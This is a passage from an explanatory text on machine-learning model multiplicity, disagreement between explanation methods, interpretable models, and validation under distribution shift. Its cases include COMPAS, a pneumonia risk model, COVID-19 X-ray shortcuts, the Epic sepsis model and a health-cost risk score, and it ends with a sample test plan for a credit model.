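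Equally accurate models can also make different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no features. No linear model gets more than 75 people right. Four models reach 75, and each is wrong about a different 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

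### How many people the choice of model affects

To measure the problem, Marx and colleagues start with the most accurate model and consider every competing model whose error rate is higher by at most a small margin ε. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competitor contradicts the best model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if one competitor replaced it. Discrepancy has a simple limit:

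discrepancy ≤ 2 × error of the best model + ε

When two models disagree about a yes-or-no outcome, one of them must be wrong, so accurate models cannot disagree often. If the best model is wrong about 5% of people and ε is one percentage point, a competing model can be wrong about at most 6%, so the two can disagree about at most 11%.

Predictions of reoffending are wrong much more often. Marx and colleagues fitted linear models to eight US data sets, including one about defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool widely used in US courts. The best model of rearrest made wrong predictions for 33% of the people in the COMPAS data. Among models with an error rate within one percentage point of the best model's, at least one gave a different prediction for 44% of people (ambiguity), and switching to a single other model could change up to 17% of predictions (discrepancy). Ambiguity ranged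 from 4% to 53% across the eight data sets. It can also differ between groups. For rearrest for violent crime, it was 73% among African-American defendants and 37% among white defendants.

These figures come from an exhaustive search for competing models. When Marx and colleagues instead trained 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions on the COMPAS data, they found an ambiguity of only 10%. A lender that compares just the few models its staff trained will probably underestimate how many applicants the choice of model affects.

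Singh and Castillo (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They used data on about 17,500 releases to study RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They collected 78 similarly accurate scoring systems that each add up whole-number points. Two systems drawn at random agreed about a random person 91% of the time, although their points for individual features varied widely. Most disagreements concerned people close to the threshold.

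The 91% describes an average pair of models, while the 44% for COMPAS describes the whole set, so the two are not directly comparable. For roughly 30% of people, at least two of the 78 systems disagreed, and a full search might have found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo only kept models with similar error rates across groups, and they required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's score. They suggest that these requirements may have reduced disagreement by ruling out some competing models.

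They propose giving each person the lowest score from any of the models. In their test data, this wrongly classified 28% of non-reoffenders as likely to reoffend, compared with 43% under a single scoring system. It also missed 31% of reoffenders, up from 17%. Frohnapfel (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, suggests telling the organisations that use a model about conflicting predictions for individuals. A loan officer could then look more closely at an applicant whom half of the lender's candidate models would have approved.

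### The same prediction from different features

Models that make the same prediction about a person may still differ in their attributions. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often this happens on 24 data sets from fields including credit, criminal justice and medicine. Thackshanaramana trained five types of model on each data set: three kinds of gradient boosting (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest and a logistic regression. Training each type with three random seeds produced 360 models.

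On average, all five models predicted the same class for 68% of the test cases. For those cases, Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP values and compared them between pairs of models using Spearman's rank correlation. Of 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, and 18.0% had one below 0.3. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. In 77% of the comparisons, the two models' top three features differed by at least one.

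XGBoost and logistic regression might both classify a COMPAS defendant as high-risk, but for different reasons. Prior convictions had the largest share of the attribution for XGBoost (38%), and age had the largest share for logistic regression (42%). Both attributions can be faithful, because the two models compute different functions. If a defendant is told that age mattered most, that explanation applies only to the model the court used.

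Models counted as making the same prediction if they agreed on the class, even if one gave a defendant a 51% risk and another gave 95%. Logistic regression was also less accurate than the others, averaging 79% across the data sets compared with about 82% or 83%.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement, citing an experiment in which XGBoost models trained with different random seeds had identical attributions. But XGBoost uses no random sampling by default, so changing the seed probably produced the same model. Attributions did differ between neural networks, even though they are the same type of model. The average correlation between pairs was 0.55, and 34% of pairs were below 0.5.

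Part of the gap may also come from the SHAP software. The study used TreeSHAP for the tree-based models and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, and these can treat correlated features differently. On five of the data sets, using LIME instead of SHAP shrank the gap between the two kinds of pair from 0.26 to 0.08. But LIME fits a linear formula to every model, which could hide real differences.

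### A reliability score for explanations

Thackshanaramana proposes a score that warns when an explanation depends on the choice of model. For one case, it is the average rank correlation between the attributions of all pairs of k models that make the same prediction:

R(x) = [2 / (k(k − 1))] × Σ ρ(attributions of model i, attributions of model j)

To test it, the study calculated the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed with them. It agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7, but in only 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. The cut-offs came from the same data as the test, so they may work less well on other data.

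The score depends on how the software ranks the attributions. The three formulas for the refused applicant score 0.67 if the attributions are ranked from most positive to most negative, as the definition implies, and −0.33 if they are ranked by size regardless of sign, which is how people usually look for the most important feature. A lender could calculate both scores while it still has several candidate models. A high score would not show that the drivers are sensible, because all the candidates may have learned the same shortcut.

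### Different explanations of one model

Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same model. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three other gradient methods to models of credit risk, COMPAS scores, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely about which regions of a photograph mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

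Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a case, but disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. The first two estimate the effect of small changes, while Integrated Gradients measures a difference from a baseline. So disagreement between two methods doesn't show that either is wrong, though someone who treats both as lists of "the most important features" will get conflicting answers.

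Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One said they would trust a loan refusal if the explanation showed that bankruptcy counted towards it, but not if another explanation showed the opposite.

In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of disagreements. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. A validator who picks whichever explanation looks sensible will also find the model sensible, which defeats the purpose of a plausibility check.

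Fourteen of these participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The paper's widely quoted figure that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do is based on 12 of these 14 people.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If several models are equally accurate, a lender can choose one that people can understand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that this should be the normal choice whenever a decision can seriously affect someone.

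Rudin argues that if a simple explanation matched a complex model everywhere, it could replace the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which ones. Even a perfect match in predictions would not show that both use the same features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on age and criminal history in a nonlinear way that the linear model captured through race.

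This objection applies mainly to methods such as LIME that approximate the model, and less to Shapley values, which can be exactly correct but still give the reader little information.

The other part of Rudin's argument is that the extra accuracy of complex models is often an illusion. On data from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS was about as accurate as the following three rules:

1. Predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20.
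2. Predict an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences.
3. Predict an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences.

Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype each one with a probability of 1%, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. But COMPAS is a special case because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published the formula.

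The credit-scoring company FICO provided another test in 2018, when it asked competitors to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and an additive model she had helped build won a prize.

Rudin argues from the Rashomon effect that if a large and varied set of models fits the data well, it probably includes one that people can read. Such a model isn't guaranteed to exist, so a lender still has to look for one. This can be hard because finding the best short list of rules or whole-number scoring system is a difficult computing problem, and many organisations lack the expertise. Rudin accepts these difficulties for high-stakes decisions. She also suggests that anyone introducing a black-box model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

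### Additive models with pairwise terms

Between three rules and a neural network there are models flexible enough for complex data that people can still inspect piece by piece, such as generalised additive models. A version often called GA²M adds terms for selected pairs of features to the single-feature curves:

score = constant + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The example score has this form, with a curve for income that rises and then flattens, a line for late payments, and a pairwise term for late payments and the other loan. To explain the applicant's score, a loan officer reads off 30, −10 and −5 and adds them up. If the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the sum is usually the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no.

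The software first fits the best model without pairs of features, as *Predictive Modeling of Hospital Readmission* (2021) describes. It then ranks all the pairs by how well they account for the residuals, the errors that remain. With 20 features, there are 190 pairs, and the modeller keeps only the most useful.

In the example, we can follow this for four customers with the same income:

| Late payments | Other loan | Effect on score | Best fit without a pairwise term | Residual |
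| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no | 0 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
| 0 | yes | 0 | −1.25 | +1.25 |
| 1 | no | −10 | −11.25 | +1.25 |
| 1 | yes | −15 | −13.75 | −1.25 |

Neither feature alone predicts the residuals, but the two together predict them exactly, so the software adds a pairwise term with the four values in the last column. The model now gives the correct effect for every customer.

The other loan's own curve subtracts 2.5 points from a score, even for a customer with no late payments. The pairwise term adds the 2.5 points back for that customer. The original formula has no separate term for the other loan, yet both versions calculate the same scores. A loan officer who looks only at the single-feature curves would wrongly tell a customer with a clean record that the loan had lowered their score.

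### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known argument for additive models comes from medicine. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used an additive model with pairwise terms to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Such predictions could help doctors decide whom to admit. In slides about the project, Caruana (2017) writes that low-risk patients would go home with antibiotics and high-risk patients would go into hospital.

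The model had learned from data on 14,199 patients that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) explains that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The patients with asthma had received aggressive care, which worked so well that they died less often than the general population.

Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care and 5% with intensive care, while 10% of other patients die. If the hospital gives all patients with asthma intensive care, the death rate in its records would be 5% for them and 10% for everyone else. A model that learns these rates correctly predicts what happened under the hospital's existing practice. But if doctors used the model to send patients with asthma home, those patients would lose the intensive care that had lowered their risk of death.

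Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not reveal the problem, because those with asthma received the same intensive care. The asthma term would even improve the measured accuracy, but a doctor who reads the term can see that something is wrong.

A post-hoc explanation might have revealed the pattern too, since an opaque model that had learned it would probably also have had negative SHAP values for asthma. But with the additive model, the doctor can see the exact term and change it. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes two ways to do this. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, or the developers can add a feature that captures the better care and retrain the model, which would then probably learn that asthma itself raises the risk.

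Setting the term to zero removes the false benefit, but the model still doesn't add the actual risk. Related features, such as a prescription for an inhaler, could still lower the predicted risk. The doctor would need to check those terms too, and know enough about each one to notice an error. Most people who treat pneumonia know about asthma, but the effect of treatment on an obscure blood test would be easier to miss.

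### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

On tabular data, the loss in accuracy is often small but not always zero. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that the most accurate model in its study, as measured by AUC, was a black box. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the outcome higher than a random case without it. The table shows this result beside three others.

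| Comparison | Interpretable model | Opaque models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, AUC | 0.900 (additive model) | 0.917 |
| Singh and Castillo, average accuracy for reoffenders and others | 70.0% (scoring system) | 70.7% |
| Thackshanaramana, average accuracy on 24 data sets | 79.2% (logistic regression) | 81.8% to 82.7% |
| Krishna and colleagues, accuracy on German credit data | 74% (logistic regression) | 69% to 75% |

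The German credit comparison used only 200 test cases, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Logistic regression is also a weak representative of interpretable models because it cannot learn curves. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines, a popular kind of additive model, were among the best methods for predicting a quantity. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) found them competitive with XGBoost and random forests on standard benchmarks. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that matched XGBoost on two data sets and was slightly less accurate on three others.

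An AUC gap of 0.017 means that the opaque model ranks about 17 more pairs correctly out of 1,000, where each pair is a random customer who defaults and a random one who repays. That could be worth a lot of money to a large lender. Rudin responds that such comparisons treat the data as fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a given version of the data. Interpreting the results helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

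*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* draws the opposite conclusion and recommends keeping the black box and explaining it. The study turns explanations into a predictor and measures how much accuracy is lost. At the correlations typical of tabular data, the loss was 1% to 2% of R², the share of variation that a model accounts for. That supports using explanations to describe a model's overall behaviour. It is not enough for an individual applicant, because a predictor that is accurate on average can still give that person the wrong advice.

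### When a readable model is still hard to interpret

The Rashomon effect persists even when people can read a model's actual calculation. On the COMPAS data, Marx and colleagues found two readable linear models with the same error rate in training and testing. The weight for being 25 or younger was 0.5 in one model and 10.3 in the other. A reader who concluded from the first model that youth hardly matters for rearrest would be mistaking an arbitrary choice of model for a fact about defendants.

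Correlated features make this worse. An additive model that uses both monthly and annual income could fit a falling curve to one and offset it with a steeper rise in the other. The lender can drop one of those two columns, but if it has twenty loosely related measures of a customer's finances, there may be no obvious one to drop.

Size also limits how well people can understand a model. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once. An additive model with 50 curves and 30 pairwise terms is still interpretable by definition, and a patient doctor could check it one graph at a time, but understanding how all 80 terms combine is much harder. A decision tree with a thousand end points is easier to use for a single applicant, whose path may contain only ten conditions, but few people could describe how the whole tree treats applicants. Rudin therefore favours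 methods that penalise every additional rule or term, so that the model grows only if accuracy improves enough to justify the added size.

For text and images, an interpretable model may not be available. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree, and he proposes restricting the language model's role instead. In a benefits office, it would extract facts such as employment and residence from a claim, and a Bayesian network, a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts can inspect, would assess eligibility. Leonelli regards the translation from text into the network's categories as the most uncertain part. If the language model wrongly recorded a claimant as employed, the network could catch the mistake only if it conflicted with other facts in the claim. Otherwise, the office would refuse the claim and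 give a clear explanation based on a job the claimant doesn't have.

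## Tests under new conditions and in actual use

A lender cannot tell from reading a credit formula whether the score will work in another region or next year, so the lender has to test it. The procedure is the same for a one-line formula and a neural network, because the tester needs only inputs, outputs and outcomes.

### Changing the inputs

The easiest tests to run don't need data on outcomes. For example, a tester can take a thousand real applications, add one late payment to each, run the model again and check that no score has risen. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a contrastive evaluation, because the tester compares versions of the same case.

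Changing one input at a time can give the wrong answer if other inputs would change with it. The earlier model learned 0.25 × annual income + 3 × monthly income, and the lender approves customers who score 18 points or more. The lender wants to know whether a customer with a clean record would still be approved after a pay cut from 40 to 35 thousand a year.

| What the tester changes | Annual income | Monthly income | Score | Decision |
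| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40 | 3.33 | 20 | approval |
| Annual income only | 35 | 3.33 | 18.75 | approval |
| Both | 35 | 2.92 | 17.5 | refusal |

The second row describes a person who cannot exist, and it makes the approval look safer than it is. Unrealistic inputs can also suggest a problem that no real customer would face. If the model had learned annual income − 6 × monthly income, it would give every real customer the same score as before. But a tester who raised only monthly income from 3.33 to 4 thousand would see the score fall from 20 to 16 and might report that the model penalises higher pay.

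To avoid creating impossible combinations of inputs, the tester can use records of real customers from before and after a job loss, or copy a whole group of related inputs from one customer to another. Impossible combinations are still worth testing separately, because they can reach a model through typing errors or a faulty software update.

### Subgroups, places and dates

Other tests measure accuracy on different sets of people. In a stratified evaluation, as D'Amour and colleagues call it, the tester calculates accuracy separately for each subgroup, such as each age band. In a shifted evaluation, the test data differ from the training data in a known way, for instance because they come from another hospital or a different make of scanner.

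A model's performance can differ even between groups of patients from the same institution. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024), a model detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second collection ran eleven months longer than the first, but the two periods overlapped, so the passage of time may not explain the whole drop.

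### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether a neural network would work at a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

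The figure of 0.931 was misleading. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. Within a single hospital, this ranking cannot separate pneumonia cases from other images, and the network's own AUC was much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

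Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They then tested whether a network would use this information if pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals. They used training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the original hospitals. When one hospital's rate was about ten times the other's, it did better on new images from the original hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

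This experiment is more convincing than the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 because it changed only one factor, while the hospitals differ in many ways. The Indiana data also contained just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC was wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital showed no significant drop in Indiana, but a moderate drop would have been hard to detect with so few cases.

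### COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many of these groups had taken their positive images from one source and their negatives from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) copied this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to see what such networks learn. They combined 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

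The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better on the Spanish images, and the gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

Tests on outside data showed that the networks had a problem, and explanations helped to identify it. DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters marking the patient's left or right side. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks to redraw negative images to look positive, and positive images to look negative. These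 networks altered the lungs, but often added or removed the letters too.

A highlighted letter is weak evidence by itself, since the experiments with planted shortcuts found that saliency maps can highlight a tag even when the model does not use it. DeGrave and colleagues therefore swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing them by about 280. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much as the letter had, and only four raised the negative image's log odds more.

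These figures are for one pair of images, but they show directly that a medically irrelevant mark could change the networks' answer.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a network can do well on data from new hospitals by relying on a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both the original and the new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both, a network that detects sex will appear to detect some of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

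Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before they train a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can distinguish positive from negative images, the shortcut is present in the data. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available collection compiled by computer scientists, but not in three collections compiled by medical professionals. It can only find shortcuts for which somebody has built a detector, so it may miss others.

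### Equally accurate models that fail differently

A model can fail in a new place because it learned a pattern from its training data that doesn't hold there. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted cancer in the training images, so any model that fit those images as well as possible would have used it.

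They focus on a different problem, which they call underspecification and relate to the Rashomon effect. If the same training could produce many models that are equally accurate on held-out data (cases of the same kind as the training data, kept back for testing), chance or convenience determines which one the developer gets.

In the earlier example, a formula with a 15-point penalty for a late payment fitted the lender's past records exactly as well as one with a 15-point penalty for having another loan. Someone in a new region earns 40 thousand and has another loan but no late payments. That person scores 20 under the first formula and 5 under the second.

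D'Amour and colleagues detect the problem by training the same model repeatedly and changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed that sets its starting values. Suppose ten such models have AUCs between 0.79 and 0.80 on held-out cases. If all ten fall to about 0.70 at a new hospital, the likely cause is a mismatch between the training data and that hospital's data, as with the surgical ink. If they range from 0.65 to 0.78, the training data did not determine how the model would behave there.

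D'Amour and colleagues found this kind of variation in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a validation study of last year's model if the developer has since retrained it, even on the same data with the same settings. However, if some of the equally accurate models behave well in new places, the developer can choose one of them without losing accuracy on ordinary cases.

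### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of health record software, released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It was a form of logistic regression, a type of model people can read, but Epic kept it proprietary. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

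Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 on about 38,000 admissions to their own hospital. The model issued alerts for 18% of the admissions but missed 67% of those with sepsis. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, IHPI, the study's co-author Karandeep Singh attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh doesn't consider Epic's analysis wrong, but he thinks its definition isn't the one that matters to patients.

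Results elsewhere also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. According to IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

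Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. By August 2025, it was in use at 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, immediately after each had introduced it. The study compared the health systems at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

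| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

At every site, the new version did better than the old one, whose AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital could not safely copy another's alert threshold. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The AUC also doesn't show what share of alerts will be false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a flagged patient was less likely to have sepsis there than in Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

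Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, the model therefore had no reliable score for almost a third of sepsis cases before the sepsis began (last row of the table).

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients during 198,494 visits, but clinicians did not see the scores, so the scores could not influence treatment or the recorded diagnoses. The AUC was 0.89, 0.94 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. They checked performance weekly and found no decline over about six months.

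The overall AUC was 0.89, but among patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department it was 0.75 under the same definition. The overall figure includes the 68% of visits in which the patient went home from the emergency department. Sepsis was very rare in this group, and these patients are comparatively easy to tell apart from those with sepsis. The overall figure therefore overstates how well the model performs for doctors on a ward.

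It also matters whether the model warns staff before they suspect sepsis themselves. Wong and colleagues found only a small fall in AUC, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they measured the model against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under the same definition of sepsis when they used only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. So the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis may partly reflect suspicions clinicians already had.

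Neither study measured whether the alerts save lives.

### A health-risk score with the wrong target

Sometimes a model predicts its target well, but the target is the wrong one to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital, including the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health.

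At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. To see how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of qualifying patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

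The model did not use race as an input. It predicted the next year's medical costs, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to the way the health system treats Black patients. The model therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

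The fault lay in the outcome that the developers had chosen for the model to predict. Feature attributions do not describe that choice, so even a faithful list of drivers could easily have failed to reveal the problem. The list might have included earlier costs, diagnoses and medications, all of which a doctor would expect in a measure of medical need.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

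Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that credit scores have a related problem, because they predict outcomes that depend on income and so carry over inequalities in employment and pay. A lender's definition of default might also miss hardship, for example by counting customers who repaid only by borrowing elsewhere as good payers.

### A test plan for a credit model

Suppose the lender wants to use its model in a second region. Before anyone sees the test results, the lender should write down which version of the model it is testing, what counts as default, when it will measure default and which results would be good enough. Otherwise, staff who want to launch the model can decide afterwards that an AUC of 0.71 is acceptable. The criteria below are invented, but a real plan could have the same form.

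| Test | Data | Pass criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One input | 1,000 recent applications, each with one more late payment | No score rises |
| Faulty record | The same applications, with monthly income entered as annual income | The system sends every case to a loan officer |
| Realistic change | Records of 500 customers before and after they lost a job | The score falls for at least 90% of them |
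| Subgroups | Past customers by age, gender and type of employment | In every group, the default rate is within 1 percentage point of the predicted rate |
| Second outcome | Customers who repaid only by taking on new debt | At equal scores, the groups' rates differ by at most 2 percentage points |
| New region | Customers from a region that supplied no training data | AUC of at least 0.75, and a 95% interval that stays above 0.70 |
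| Later date | Loans from the year after the training data end | The same AUC criterion, and at most 5% default among customers who scored 18 to 20 |
| Repeated training | Ten models trained with different random seeds | All ten give the same decision for at least 95% of applicants |
| Silent run | Three months of live applications, with scores hidden from staff | At least 99.9% of scores match an independent recalculation |

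The 5% limit comes from the lender's costs. If a repaid loan earns 500 and a default loses 9,500, the lender breaks even when 5% of customers default. The limit applies to customers just above the threshold because a low default rate among all approved customers could hide heavy losses in that group.

The precision of the AUC estimate depends more on the number of defaults than on the number of customers. With 200 defaults among several thousand loans, the 95% interval around an AUC of 0.78 extends about 0.04 in each direction, so the model would pass. With only 40 defaults, the interval would be about twice as wide, and the model would fail with the same AUC. A small subgroup may have too few defaults to support any conclusion, and the plan should treat that result as inconclusive, not as a pass.

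The lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, so its tests only cover the kinds of people it already lends to. It could extend those tests by approving small loans for a random sample of people who score between 15 and 18.

The plan should also state what the lender will do if the model fails. The lender might restrict the model to the original region or train a new model. Each new version needs fresh test data, because if the lender kept retraining and testing on the same data, a model would eventually pass by luck. After launch, the lender can repeat the subgroup and default checks every quarter.

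A hospital could adapt most of this plan for a sepsis model. It would count only scores produced before clinicians first act, report results separately for the emergency department and the wards, and limit false alerts to a number its nurses can manage. Dutta and colleagues set their performance targets in advance, including one threshold that would catch at least 80% of cases and another at which at least 15% of flagged visits would involve sepsis. The model caught 82% of cases at the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, but only 11% of flagged visits involved sepsis, so a hospital that required both targets at once would have rejected that threshold.

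### Validation or explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use. Because explanations can mislead decisions about individual patients, they recommend rigorous validation inside and outside the original hospital as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Babic and colleagues, quoted by the journalist Pearson, likewise call the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare "likely overstated".

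The sepsis model supports this view. The Michigan test measured how many patients the model missed. No attribution could have shown this, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of every alert would have left out the patients who never triggered one.

Validation covers only the conditions someone has tested, and the other cases show how serious this limit can be. A COVID-19 network that relies on a shortcut can still pass a test at a new hospital if the shortcut also works there. The health-risk score would probably have passed a test at any hospital that measured success by cost. Epic's own validation of its first model gave reassuring results because of how Epic defined sepsis and when it counted an alert as early. Calling a model "validated" therefore means little unless the developer also states which patients it was tested on, against which outcome, and at what point in their care.

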